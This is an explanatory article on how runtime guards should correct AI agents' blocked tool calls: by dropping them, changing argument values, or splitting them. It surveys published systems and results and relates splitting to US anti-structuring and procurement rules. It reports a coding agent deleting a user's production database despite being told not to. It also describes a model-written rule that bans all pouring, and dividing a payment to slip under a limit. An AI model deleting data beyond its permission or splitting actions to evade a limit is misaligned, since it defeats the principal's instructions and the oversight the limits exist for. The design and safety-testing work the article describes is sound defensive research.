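Taleb and colleagues propose a guard that generates every modification it can make, discards those that break the rule, and ranks the rest by an order of preference that the designer supplies. The designer therefore has to decide in advance when dropping an action should rank highest.

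### When dropping is right

The clearest case is a rule against the act itself, such as the ban on cancelling non-refundable tickets that Sankar and colleagues' guard enforced.

An agent can sometimes drop a prohibited action and still complete its task. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database, although the user had told it to make no destructive changes without permission. The paper sketches how a guard could have handled such a case. An agent told to update a database's structure proposes to delete two tables. The guard rejects the command and explains why, and the agent adds a column instead. It can still complete the task because the task didn't require deleting anything.

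Dropping is also right when the rules permit a variant of the action but the variant is useless. If a principal wants two concert tickets for a couple and the budget covers only one, buying one ticket changes a single value and respects the budget, but it wastes the money. A guard can detect this only if somebody has stated that the couple needs both tickets, as with the rule that the caterer's payments must add up to the bill.

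A variant may also be plausible but dangerous to guess at. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, imagine a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means a son, but a friend or a new employee could have the same name. Suppose a guard has blocked a transfer to one Bob and could redirect it to another. Let *p* be the probability that the second Bob is the right one, *b* the benefit of getting it right without asking, and *l* the loss from getting it wrong. Compared with dropping the transfer and asking the user, redirecting it is worthwhile only if

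*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *l*, or equivalently *p* > *l* / (*b* + *l*).

If a correct guess saves the user $5 worth of trouble and a wrong one loses the $100 for good, *p* has to exceed 100/105, or about 95 per cent. If the user could reverse a mistaken transfer with $5 worth of trouble, *p* would only have to exceed 50 per cent.

This calculation assumes that dropping the action causes no more than a short delay. In some systems, inaction is a hazard. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, designed guards for the small computers that run industrial equipment, and tested them on a water treatment system. Malware in a controller can forge a command, which the guard can suppress, but it can also withhold a command that the equipment needs, so these guards can issue the missing command themselves. Stopping can also be abrupt. When Wang and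 colleagues had a language model write a rule to prevent collisions by a self-driving car, the rule made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. Their own rule adjusts the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking. For an office agent, the equivalent hazard is missing a deadline. If the guard drops a tax payment on the due date, the payment may be late by the time anyone answers a question about it.

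### Cancelling one flight to book another

A dropped action can also spoil the rest of the plan. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a trip forward by a day, and the traveller's employer caps any fare at $500. The agent plans two calls:

1. Cancel(old flight)
2. Book(new flight, $620)

Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's flight and then tries to book a replacement that breaks a rule. A guard that checks one call at a time allows the cancellation, which breaks no rule, and then blocks the booking, leaving the traveller without a flight.

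Neither theory prevents this. The booking violates the cap by itself, so under the 1999 definition the only repair deletes the booking and keeps the cancellation. The general recipe of Ligatti and colleagues gives the same result, because for an invalid sequence it outputs the *longest valid prefix*, meaning the longest opening stretch that obeys the rule. Here that is the cancellation alone. Both answers are correct for the rules as written, but no rule mentions that the traveller needs a flight. One has to be added:

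if Cancel(old flight) is in the plan, then Book(*f*, *x*) is in the plan for some flight *f* and fare *x*.

Dropping only the booking now breaks this rule, so a repair that only deletes calls has to drop both. The traveller then keeps the old flight and can try again.

The cancellation comes before the booking but makes sense only if the booking follows, so a guard that checked only the steps after a blocked action would miss it. Suppose the plan also emails the hotel about the new arrival time and orders a birthday present. Starting from the blocked booking, the guard should drop every action that depends on something already dropped, and repeat this until there are no more such actions. This removes the cancellation and the email but keeps the present. Keeping only the longest valid prefix would also remove the present if the plan ordered it after the booking.

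The rule about cancelling is also harder to enforce than the fare cap. The cap is a *safety property*, which means that once a sequence of actions has broken it, no later action can repair the violation. The cancelling rule isn't a safety property, because a traveller who has cancelled one flight can still comply by booking another. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if a program may attempt any sequence of actions, a guard that must pass on each action of a valid sequence before it processes the next can enforce only safety properties. This holds for all four types of automaton, so the ability to edit actions doesn't let a guard enforce other properties if it can't delay actions.

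A guard that can wait can hold back the cancellation until the agent proposes a booking, then release both calls if the booking is within the cap and neither if it isn't. Ligatti and colleagues model transactions this way, with a log of intended actions that the guard either carries out together or discards. But holding an action back fails when the agent needs its result to continue, for instance when cancelling produces a credit that pays for the new ticket. In that case, the agent has to submit the whole plan before the first step runs. In this example the agent already knows the $620 fare, so the guard can reject the plan before the agent cancels anything.

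A plan that was checked in advance can still fail, because the fare can rise or the last seat can sell while the agent is cancelling. Booking first and cancelling afterwards is safer, if the traveller can hold both tickets for a while. "Never cancel before booking a replacement" is a safety property, so even a guard that checks one call at a time can enforce it.

If another flight costs $500 or less, the agent could keep the cancellation and replace the $620 booking with the cheaper one instead of dropping both calls. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both count as repairs under the 1999 definition. Dropping both calls is then right only if no cheaper flight suits the traveller.

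### Guards that stop a task or ask first

AgentSpec, the system that Wang and colleagues built, is a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response. For the transfer to Bob, the event is an attempted transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can call for any of four responses:

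- stop the task;
- pause until the user approves or refuses the action;
- run an action that the rule's author chose in advance;
- tell the language model about the violation and let it plan a different action.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot, using ten categories of hazardous tasks and a set of safe ones. Without the rules, the robot carried out 78.57 per cent of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 68.75 per cent of those that would damage property. With them, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category, but its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show how well stopping works against foreseen hazards.

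In one task, the robot has to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Its plan is to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. Pouring triggers the rule, so the guard stops the task only at the last step, when the robot is already holding a full mug beside the laptop. This is a better place to stop than between two flights, but in both cases the task stopped there only because that was where the rule was triggered.

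A rule can also cause safe actions to be dropped. When a language model wrote the rules, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

Tests on a coding agent show the value of asking the user before dropping an action. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 programs that the agent was about to run in response to risky instructions. Acting as the user, Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm, including all 24 flagged for unsafely unpacking stored data. Stopping every flagged program would have dropped about one harmless program for every five harmful ones.

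Batole and colleagues built RefineAct, a guard that derives its rules from the user's request. A language model translates the request into a formal goal and then into a list of steps, each with a condition that must hold before it and a result that holds after it. When the agent proposes an action, the guard lets it proceed, asks the user to confirm it, or blocks it and gives the agent feedback. A blocked action either needs revision, usually because an earlier step is missing, or is rejected because its input matches a dangerous pattern.

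Batole and colleagues tested the guard on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. With the guard, the share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77 to 39 per cent, and average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The rise in helpfulness is surprising because the guard blocks more than a quarter of all actions, but its decisions on individual actions help explain it.

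| Verdict | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 548 | 50.7% |
| Proceed if the user confirms | 231 | 21.4% |
| Revise | 292 | 27.0% |
| Reject | 10 | 0.9% |

Nearly all the blocked actions needed revision, and in 198 of those 292 cases (68 per cent) the agent reached an approved action within three attempts. Most often the guard identified a missing step, the agent carried it out, and the original action was then approved. So the guard mostly postponed actions, and its feedback also served as advice on how to finish the task. Some of the gain may come from the quality of that advice, because OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, wrote the list of steps. The paper is inconsistent about the agent's own model, naming the much smaller GPT-4o-mini in one place and o1 in another.

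The feedback worked best for software development, where 95 per cent of revisions succeeded, and worst for smart-home devices and robots, where 51 per cent did. The guard also raised the average task time from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

The guard can enforce only what the translation captures. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to send Alice $500 if the balance exceeds $1,000. The resulting steps require the agent to look up the balance before the transfer, but none of them compares the balance with $1,000. If the balance were $800, only the user's confirmation could prevent the payment. Similarly, if the steps for the flight plan put the cancellation first with no condition, the guard would approve it before evaluating the booking.

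RefineAct also has a gap where dropping matters most. If three attempts at revision fail, the agent takes the last action it proposed, unless that action was to declare the task finished. A guard that lets the agent act after failed revisions isn't sound by Ligatti and colleagues' definition. Taking the action may do little harm when the missing step was a routine lookup, but when the action would delete a production database, a third failure is a reason to drop it.

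## When should a value in the action be changed?

Changing a value usually preserves more of an action than dropping the whole action does. The caterer receives $10,000 instead of nothing, and a conflicting meeting moves to a later hour instead of being canceled. But a small change can make a useful action harmful, and the risk depends mainly on what the value represents.

### Quantities and identities

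Some arguments of a tool call are *quantities*, such as an amount, a time or a speed. Their values lie on a scale, so the permitted value nearest to the proposed one is often a reasonable substitute. Other arguments are *identities*, which pick out one particular thing, such as a recipient, an account or a file. Two identities can look almost the same yet refer to unrelated things.

| Argument | Proposed value | Nearest permitted value | Result |
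|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | $12,000 | $10,000 | The caterer gets most of the money |
| Start of a meeting | 8:45 | 9:00 | The meeting starts 15 minutes late |
| Payee's account | 40718 | 40719 | A stranger gets the money |
| File to delete | report_v1 | report_v2 | The agent deletes the current version |

A guard can't use data type to decide which values it may adjust, because account numbers consist of digits but serve as identities. It helps to ask whether a halfway value would make sense. A payment of $11,000 lies halfway between $10,000 and $12,000, but no payee lies halfway between a caterer and a florist. An update repair that counts changed values doesn't make this distinction, since a new amount and a new payee each count as one change.

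When a value identifies something, such as a card or a person, correcting it usually requires looking up the right value rather than choosing the most similar one. If a refund must go to the card that paid for the order, the order record shows which card that is, and its number may look nothing like the one the agent proposed. If no record shows which value is right, as when a transfer could go to either of two people named Bob, any new value is a guess.

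The size of a change to a quantity can also be misleading, because usefulness doesn't always decline gradually. A taxi to the airport can come ten minutes late with little harm, unless the delay makes the traveller miss the flight.

### The nearest safe action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many such programs control robots and vehicles, whose actions are quantities such as a steering angle, and some of their mistakes would be dangerous even during training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 works that guarantee safety throughout, and found three ways of dealing with an unsafe action:

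- *replacement* executes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a prepared emergency manoeuvre or a random choice among the safe actions;
- *projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposed one;
- *masking* lets the program choose only among safe actions in the first place.

Let *a* be the proposed action and *s* the current state, and let φ(*s*, *â*) be 1 if a check has verified that action *â* is safe in that state. Projection then executes

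*ã* = arg min dist(*a*, *â*), over all *â* with φ(*s*, *â*) = 1,

which means the verified action at the smallest distance from *a*.

Suppose a car can steer between −30° and 30°, but only angles between −10° and 10° are safe on this stretch of road, and the program outputs 24°.

| Method | Angle executed |
|---|---|
| Replacement by a fixed fallback | 0°, if the fallback is to drive straight on |
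| Replacement at random | Any angle from −10° to 10°, all equally likely |
| Projection | 10° |
| Masking | 8° |

Krasowski and colleagues devised a masking method for quantities that scales the whole range of outputs, here −30° to 30°, into the safe range of −10° to 10°. An output of 24° becomes (24 + 30) × 20/60 − 10 = 8°, but a harmless 6° also changes, to 2°. A program that trains with the mask can learn to allow for this. A guard that treated payments the same way would change amounts that broke no rule, and so would fail Ligatti and colleagues' test of transparency.

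When an agent chooses from a list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others in proportion. If the agent gives a probability of 60 per cent to paying a forbidden account, 30 per cent to a second account and 10 per cent to a third, the mask raises the last two to 75 and 25 per cent. This works well for moves in a game, but if the agent was meant to pay a caterer whose account is forbidden, it now pays somebody else. Projection may not be possible, because there may be no way to define a distance between discrete actions, as Krasowski and colleagues point out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also pairs masks with discrete actions and projection with continuous ones.

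Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a small drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while unprotected programs still committed some after their training had levelled off. On the drone task, the harder of the two, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention least often. Projection also ran into numerical errors that left it without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the problem already has a suitable mathematical formulation.

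Staying close to the proposed action thus brought no advantage in this benchmark. That result probably has little bearing on tool calls, though. A hovering drone adjusts constantly, and no particular adjustment matters to anyone as long as the drone stays up, but a principal who asks for a $12,000 payment cares how much of it arrives.

Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which lies on the border of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and they suggest aiming some way inside the border, by a margin that the program learns. Budgets have a similar problem, because an agent that lowers a payment to exactly what remains of the month's limit can't pay any other bill that month.

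A filter can also combine replacement and projection. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) starts from a filter that switches to the safest available action whenever the proposed one is unsafe, which disregards the task and makes the robot's movements jerky. The improved filter samples candidate actions, discards those whose estimated safety is too low, and executes the remaining one closest to the proposed action. For a block-stacking task, it samples 200 candidates, half close to the proposed action and half from a policy trained for safety. If none passes, it executes that policy's average action.

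All these methods require knowing which actions are safe, and projection works best when the safe actions form a single block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the safe set is *convex*, meaning that every point on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. The nearest safe action is then unique. Office rules often leave gaps between permitted values. If deliveries may arrive before 12:00 or after 14:00 and the agent proposes 13:00, the nearest permitted times are an hour away in both directions.

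### Learning from a corrected action

With projection, the program gets no feedback on how far off its proposal was. Under a $10,000 cap, proposals of $10,001 and $1,000,000 both become payments of $10,000 and have the same consequences. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. They show that if the program estimates the value of its actions perfectly, all unsafe proposals with the same correction get the same estimate, so the program can't use the estimates to move its proposals back towards the safe range.

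The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

*w* · ‖*u* − *u*′‖²,

where *u* is the proposed action, *u*′ the corrected one and *w* a weight. With amounts in thousands of dollars and *w* = 1, proposing $11,000 costs 1 and proposing $12,000 costs 4, so the program can tell that the first was closer.

How much harm aliasing does depends on where the correction is made. In one arrangement, the correction is part of the program's environment, and the program receives only the results. In the other, the correction is part of the program, which can calculate how changing its proposal would affect the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues tested both on four simulated tasks. For programs that always choose the same action in the same state, the first arrangement clearly did better on three of the tasks when neither had a remedy for aliasing. With remedies, the second usually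 matched or beat the first, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Aliasing can also prevent learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failed attempt to learn to balance a pole on a cart. The safety filter mapped 55 per cent of the possible actions onto a single one, and the program's estimates of value differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction encourages the program to choose actions that the filter doesn't change.

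*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the value estimator learn from both the executed action and the proposed one. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, however, learning from the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, and penalising unsafe proposals worked best with both.

Even if an agent built on a language model never trains with its guard, a silent correction can mislead it within a single task. If the guard lowers the payment to the caterer and reports only that the call succeeded, the agent will tell its principal that the invoice is settled. A guard that changes a value therefore has to report the new value to the agent.

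### Searching for a call that the rules permit

The guard by Sankar and colleagues, LeanGuard, has an exact rule for admitting a call, and its search for repairs builds on that rule. Let *c* be the context of a decision, which consists of the proposed call, the relevant facts from trusted records, and the history of earlier events. Then

*D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ (some *p*(*c*)) ∧ (every *r*(*c*)) ∧ (no *f*(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*).

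Here *p* stands for the *permits* that apply to the call, *r* for the *requirements* and *f* for the *forbids*. A permit places an action in an authorised class, and without one the guard refuses the call. A requirement adds a condition, for instance that the customer has confirmed an exchange. A forbid blocks the call even if a permit allows it. The last term means that the guard refuses the call when data are missing or malformed, so a call can't get through just because a record is incomplete.

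Now let *x* be the arguments of a call that the guard has refused, and let *c*(*x*′) be the same context with the arguments *x*′ in their place. A repair is an *x*′ for which

*x*′ ∈ *C*, EditOK(*x*, *x*′), and *D*(*c*(*x*′)) = allow.

*C* is a finite set of candidate edits, and EditOK tests whether an edit preserves the user's intent. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can lower the proposed amount to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

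Projection would also give 40, but the search chooses by the order of a list instead of by distance. It checks up to 32 candidates in an order of preference fixed beforehand and returns the first one it can prove acceptable. With the list 60, 50, 40, 30, it would return 40, but it would return 10 if 10 came first.

Each repair comes with a proof that Lean checks. The proof holds only for the context in which the search found it, so the edited call must still pass the guard as usual, in case the account balance has changed since. If the search finds nothing, a permitted call may still exist outside *C*.

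The proof also can't show that an edit suits the user. It shows that the rules allow the new call and that EditOK accepts the edit, but the people who write EditOK can get it wrong. In the budget example, the proof is equally valid whether the 70 units were for printer paper, where 40 would buy a useful part of the order, or for a single train ticket, which 40 wouldn't buy.

### What the repairs changed

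Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the simulated customer-service conversations. Their guard stopped 1,702 calls, 1,613 because the policy denied them and the rest because of malformed arguments or software faults. Most of the denied calls needed something other than new values.

| What the denied call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool that the agent is allowed to use | 534 |
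| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

Changing a value could help with 252 of the denials, fewer than one in six. The search proved that an edited call was acceptable for 88 of these, taking a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70 milliseconds. Of the other 164, 47 had no candidates to try.

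| Edit | Denials searched | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a return to the original payment method | 64 | 64 |
| Pay for a flight change by card instead of a travel certificate | 52 | 18 |
| Request payment of a different telecom bill | 58 | 4 |
| Use a different payment method for a retail order | 2 | 2 |
| Other edits | 29 | 0 |

All 88 repairs picked another entry from a short list, such as the customer's payment methods or bills. None changed a quantity, although the budget example does. Each value identified a particular item, and the repairs worked because the customer's records contained the alternatives.

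Changing the value is most convincing for the refunds, since the order record shows where the money came from. It is less convincing for the flight changes. The rules accept a card, but a customer who had hoped to use up a travel certificate would be spending money instead, and might prefer not to change the flight at all.

The agents never received these repairs. In 22 of the 88 cases, however, the agent later issued the repaired call on its own, and the task succeeded in 16 of those 22 (73 per cent). It succeeded in only 7 of the other 66 (11 per cent). The difference is suggestive, but it doesn't show that delivering the repairs would have raised the success rate.

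The main difficulty is that the agents sorted themselves into the two groups. An agent that works out the right payment method after a refusal is probably also better at the rest of the task. The smallest model accounts for 32 of the 88 repairs and solved fewer than half of its tasks with the guard in place, while one of the larger models accounts for only 9 and solved more than 80 per cent. If the stronger models found the correction more often, that alone would produce a gap. Some of the 66 tasks may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the refused call. Measuring the effect would require giving the repair to a random half of the agents and withholding it from the rest.

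Sankar and colleagues describe one case in which the two kinds of correction agree. The smallest model requested payment of a telecom bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search proved that requesting payment of the customer's overdue bill would be acceptable. In another task with the same bills, the agent switched to the overdue bill by itself after receiving an explanation of the refusal, and succeeded.

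### When an explanation helps more, and when neither does

Instead of editing the call for the agent, a system can refuse it and explain why. Sankar and colleagues compared refusals that said only that the call did not run with refusals that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With hints, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, mostly because agents stopped repeating themselves. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of the total refused.

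The effect on whole tasks was smaller. The success rate rose from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, which could be chance (*p* = 0.13), and agents without any guard reached 72.7 per cent. Still, an explanation can help when a step or confirmation is missing, which editing the arguments cannot fix, and those problems were more common than wrong values.

Neither method helps an agent that lacks the authority to act. Sankar and colleagues also tested their guard on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attempts to manipulate the agent, and let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

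In 1,918 cases, an agent solved an ordinary task without the guard and failed it with the guard. In 992 of them, the first action the guard blocked was registering a medical patient, and in another 810 it was some other change that the agent had no authority or approval to make. Changing the amount or recipient would not have helped in these cases. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change to the records, the success rate stayed at about 75 per cent.

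### Editing one field instead of rewriting the call

An agent that corrects its own call may rewrite all of it and change values that were fine. *ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to edit only what is wrong. The model receives the faulty call, a code for the type of error, a pointer to the field in question, and its own earlier attempts. It has at most two attempts, and in each it can propose a patch of up to two operations, such as adding one field and replacing another, or *abstain* and leave the call uncorrected.

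A mask discards patches that are malformed, refer to fields that don't exist, or change fields the designer has declared immutable. The immutable fields resemble the rigid columns that Bertossi and colleagues use to keep a repair from changing a customer's age. A separate program then validates the patched call, which runs only if it is valid. During training, the model is rewarded for a call that achieves the intended result, with deductions for unintended edits, extra attempts, prohibited actions and long outputs.

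Hu and colleagues tested it on valid calls they had deliberately damaged, for example by removing a required field or giving a value the wrong type. They compared it with three other methods that received the same information about each error. The first rewrote the whole call. The second also rewrote the whole call, but used a grammar to force the output into the right format. The third had learned from examples to write patches, but had no mask and could not abstain. An edit counts as unintended if it changes a field other than the one the error report points to.

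| Method | Success | Unintended edits per 100 calls | Length of output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the call | 91.5% | 18.8 | 137 |
| Rewrite it in a forced format | 88.8% | 17.4 | 146 |
| Patches learned from examples | 90.8% | 4.9 | 45 |
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 1.7 | 34 |

The success rates were similar, but rewriting a call produced eleven times as many unintended edits as ContractRL did. Forcing the format made calls valid but did not ensure they were correct. In a second comparison, where the methods did not all see the same error information, forcing the format produced valid calls 99 per cent of the time but had the lowest success rate, 86.6 per cent.

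Allowing larger patches, with four operations and three attempts, raised success only from 93.1 to 93.6 per cent and tripled unintended edits from 1.9 to 5.7 per 100 calls. This is evidence for preferring small corrections, at least when most of the call was already right.

The model succeeded with 95 per cent of calls that had a single fault, but only 79 per cent of those with several faults or an ambiguous error report. When a task needed eight calls in a row, it got all of them right 65 per cent of the time.

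Several of the failures involve IDs. In one, the model changed the ID of an entry in a list. The validator accepted the new ID because its format was valid, but it belonged to the wrong item. In another, the model tried to replace an account's ID, and the system rejected the patch because that field was immutable. Without the mask, 26 unsafe calls reached execution, compared with none in the complete system.

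A damaged call, like the scanned budget that Flesca and colleagues repaired, has a correct original to restore. The caterer's $12,000 payment contained no error, so a model's skill at restoring damaged values is weak evidence of how well it would choose a smaller amount or a different date.

### When to leave the value alone

The option to abstain also affects safety. When Hu and colleagues removed the model's learned choice between retrying and abstaining, success fell from 93.75 to 90.6 per cent and seven unsafe calls got through. The complete system abstained in 7.2 per cent of cases. (The rates of success and abstention add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, so if both refer to the same cases, some abstentions must have counted as successes.)

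In a further test, the model gave each patch a confidence score and abstained whenever the score fell below a threshold.

| Threshold | Cases in which it proposed a patch | Share of those patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.70 | 81.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 66.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 40.5% | 1.7% |

As with the transfer to Bob, the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. In 1,000 cases, the lowest threshold yields about 880 good patches and 68 bad ones, and the highest about 398 good and 7 bad. Moving from the lowest to the highest avoids 61 bad patches but gives up 482 good ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad patch is at least about eight times the benefit of a good one.

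## When should the action be split?

An agent can split an action instead of dropping it or changing a value in it. It can *divide* the action into smaller ones that each satisfy the constraint, such as paying the caterer $7,000 and then $5,000 instead of $12,000 at once. This completes the action without asking anyone. The agent can also *separate* the action by carrying out the part that the rules permit and holding the rest until someone with authority decides.

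### Holding one refund out of ten

Suppose a shop's agent proposes ten refunds in one batch, and any refund above $200 needs a supervisor's approval. Nine are below the limit and total $810. The tenth is for $450.

| Correction | Customers refunded in full today | What happens to the $450 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Block the batch | 0 | Nothing, and nine other customers wait too |
| Drop the tenth refund | 9 | The customer gets nothing and may never hear why |
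| Lower it to $200 | 9 | The customer is $250 short |
| Divide it into $200, $200 and $50 | 10 | The customer gets it all, without the supervisor's approval |
| Send nine and hold the tenth | 9 | The supervisor decides |

Holding the tenth refund is the best of these options. The other nine customers get their money without waiting for a decision that doesn't concern them, and the supervisor still decides on the full $450.

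Whether a guard can find this correction depends on how it represents the batch. If the agent submits all ten refunds as a list inside one tool call, the call is a single row, and deleting it cancels all ten refunds. If the guard first unpacks the list into ten rows, the only repair under the 1999 definition deletes the tenth and keeps the rest.

Deleting a refund is still not the same as holding it. To express the difference, one can add a rule that every requested refund must be either sent or held:

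for all *c* and *a*: if Requested(*c*, *a*), then Sent(*c*, *a*) or Held(*c*, *a*).

If the repair can't change the list of requests or add an approval that nobody gave, the only minimal repair now is to move the tenth refund from the "sent" table to the "held" table. Holding any of the other nine as well would be a needless change.

The refunds can be split here because each is useful without the others. Suppose instead that the ten customers had made a joint complaint and agreed to withdraw it only when all ten had their money. Sending nine refunds would then cost $810 without resolving the complaint, so the whole batch should wait. The cancelled flight and its replacement should also be kept together for this reason.

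A held action is also easy to forget. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a family's Thanksgiving plan in which the father is to collect Grandma on his way from the airport. His flight is late, so an AI agent reassigns the drivers and leaves out Grandma's pickup. The paper's system, also called Mnemosyne, rejects the new schedule because a commitment can't silently disappear. The system can store an obligation as a record with a trigger, a follow-up step and an expiry date. For the held refund, the trigger could be the supervisor's decision and the expiry date the day by which the shop has promised to pay. The trigger only makes the system propose the refund, which then has to pass the usual checks.

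### Dividing an action in repair theory

In repair theory, the closest equivalent to splitting an action is deleting one row and inserting several. Neither the 1999 definition nor the definition of an update repair includes splitting as a separate operation, so the repaired data doesn't show that payments of $7,000 and $5,000 came from the original $12,000 payment. Paying the caterer $7,000 and a florist $5,000 would count as an equally large change, because it would also delete one row and insert two.

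A definition meant for actions could add the missing link between a row and the rows that replace it. It could allow several rows to replace one only if they keep its payee and invoice number and their amounts add up to the original. A guard that used this definition would have a record of which payments belong together, which it needs to judge whether the split is legitimate.

### Does the limit exist to cap the total?

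The cap on the caterer's payment applies to each payment by itself. If *L* is the limit and *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ are the amounts of related payments, the cap requires

*a*ᵢ ≤ *L* for every *i*.

To test a split, restate the cap as a limit on the total:

*a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ ≤ *L*.

If a limit is meant to cap the total, splitting an action into parts that together exceed the limit follows its wording but defeats its purpose.

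When the parts of a split action add up to the original, their total always exceeds the limit, because the original did. Adding up the parts therefore can't show whether splitting a blocked action is legitimate, which depends entirely on why the limit exists.

| Limit | Likely reason | Does the total matter? | Is dividing acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email can be at most 20 megabytes | The mail server can't handle larger messages | No | Yes |
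| An employee can spend at most $10,000 without approval | A manager should review larger commitments | Yes | No |
| A card can pay out at most $1,000 a day | A thief's takings in one day should be limited | Yes, within each day | Only across days |

Sending 30 megabytes of photographs in two emails is consistent with the purpose of the mail limit. But if a company adopted the same limit to stop staff from mailing out its customer database, sending the database in two emails would be as bad as sending it in one. A guard can't determine the purpose from the wording, which is the same in both cases, so whoever writes the constraint has to record whether it limits each action or the total.

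In the caterer example, suppose the $10,000 cap is only the largest amount the payment software accepts. The agent can then split the $12,000 invoice into two payments if the principal agrees. If the cap is instead the limit of the agent's spending authority, it applies to the total, so splitting the invoice would still exceed it. The decision then goes to someone who can approve the full amount.

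The agent might still pay $10,000 now and hold the last $2,000, since that keeps the total within the limit. But the manager would then be reviewing the invoice after most of the money had gone, and could withhold only $2,000 if the invoice turned out to be wrong. A spending limit should therefore apply to the full invoice instead of the amount paid so far. Under that rule, the agent can't pay any part of a $12,000 invoice until the manager approves it.

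The guard also needs a definition of *related*. Grouping payments by invoice number is a good start, but a supplier could issue two invoices for the same dinner. Adding up everything paid to one supplier in a month would catch that, but would also block two $6,000 invoices for unrelated events. When nobody has recorded the purpose of a limit, it is probably safer to treat it as a limit on the total, because a mistake would usually lead to a delay and a question.

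### Laws against dividing transactions

Legislators have dealt with this problem too. In the United States, banks must ordinarily report cash transactions above $10,000. Blankenship reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) that certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico that handle money transfers and similar services must report cash transactions starting at $1,000. The reports help investigators trace large movements of cash, and would be of little use if people could avoid them by splitting their deposits.

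Since 1986, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code has made it a crime to structure a cash transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". Attempting this or helping someone do it is also a crime. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

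The offence of structuring depends on purpose. Someone who divides $14,000 into two $7,000 deposits to avoid a report is structuring, but a shop that deposits $7,000 of takings on each of two evenings is not. A program given only the amounts couldn't distinguish the two.

US government purchasing has a similar rule. Agencies can use simplified procedures for purchases below certain values, but the U.S. Code forbids them to divide a larger purchase to qualify. It also requires them to promote competition as far as practicable. The version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that took effect in March 2026 contains the detailed rules. Its *Part 13* (2026) bars officials from breaking up a requirement "merely to" use the simplified procedures or avoid the rules for purchases above the lowest threshold. It also advises them to put related items, such as spare parts for vehicles, in one request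 for offers.

The government is rewriting the FAR, but the ban remains. The model text for the new Part 13, published as *FAR Overhaul*, applies the ban to requirements whose "aggregate value" exceeds the threshold. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, virtually all federal agencies had already adopted the model texts when the formal proposal for Part 13 appeared on 18 September 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* repeats the ban for the smallest purchases.

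These purchasing rules apply to the agency's total need, however many orders it places. This is the same remedy as comparing the caterer's invoice with the cap. Legislators wrote separate bans, which also suggests that a threshold on single transactions doesn't cover their total without an additional rule.

None of these laws applies to a company paying its caterer by bank transfer, but the phrase "merely to" closely fits an agent's situation. An agent that proposes $12,000, gets blocked, and then proposes $7,000 and $5,000 has no reason to split the payment except the limit. If the caterer had billed a $5,000 deposit and a $7,000 balance from the start, there would be a separate reason for two payments. So when a limit exists to cap the total, a guard shouldn't offer a split as its correction, because the split's only purpose would be to get under the limit.

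### What if only one part goes through?

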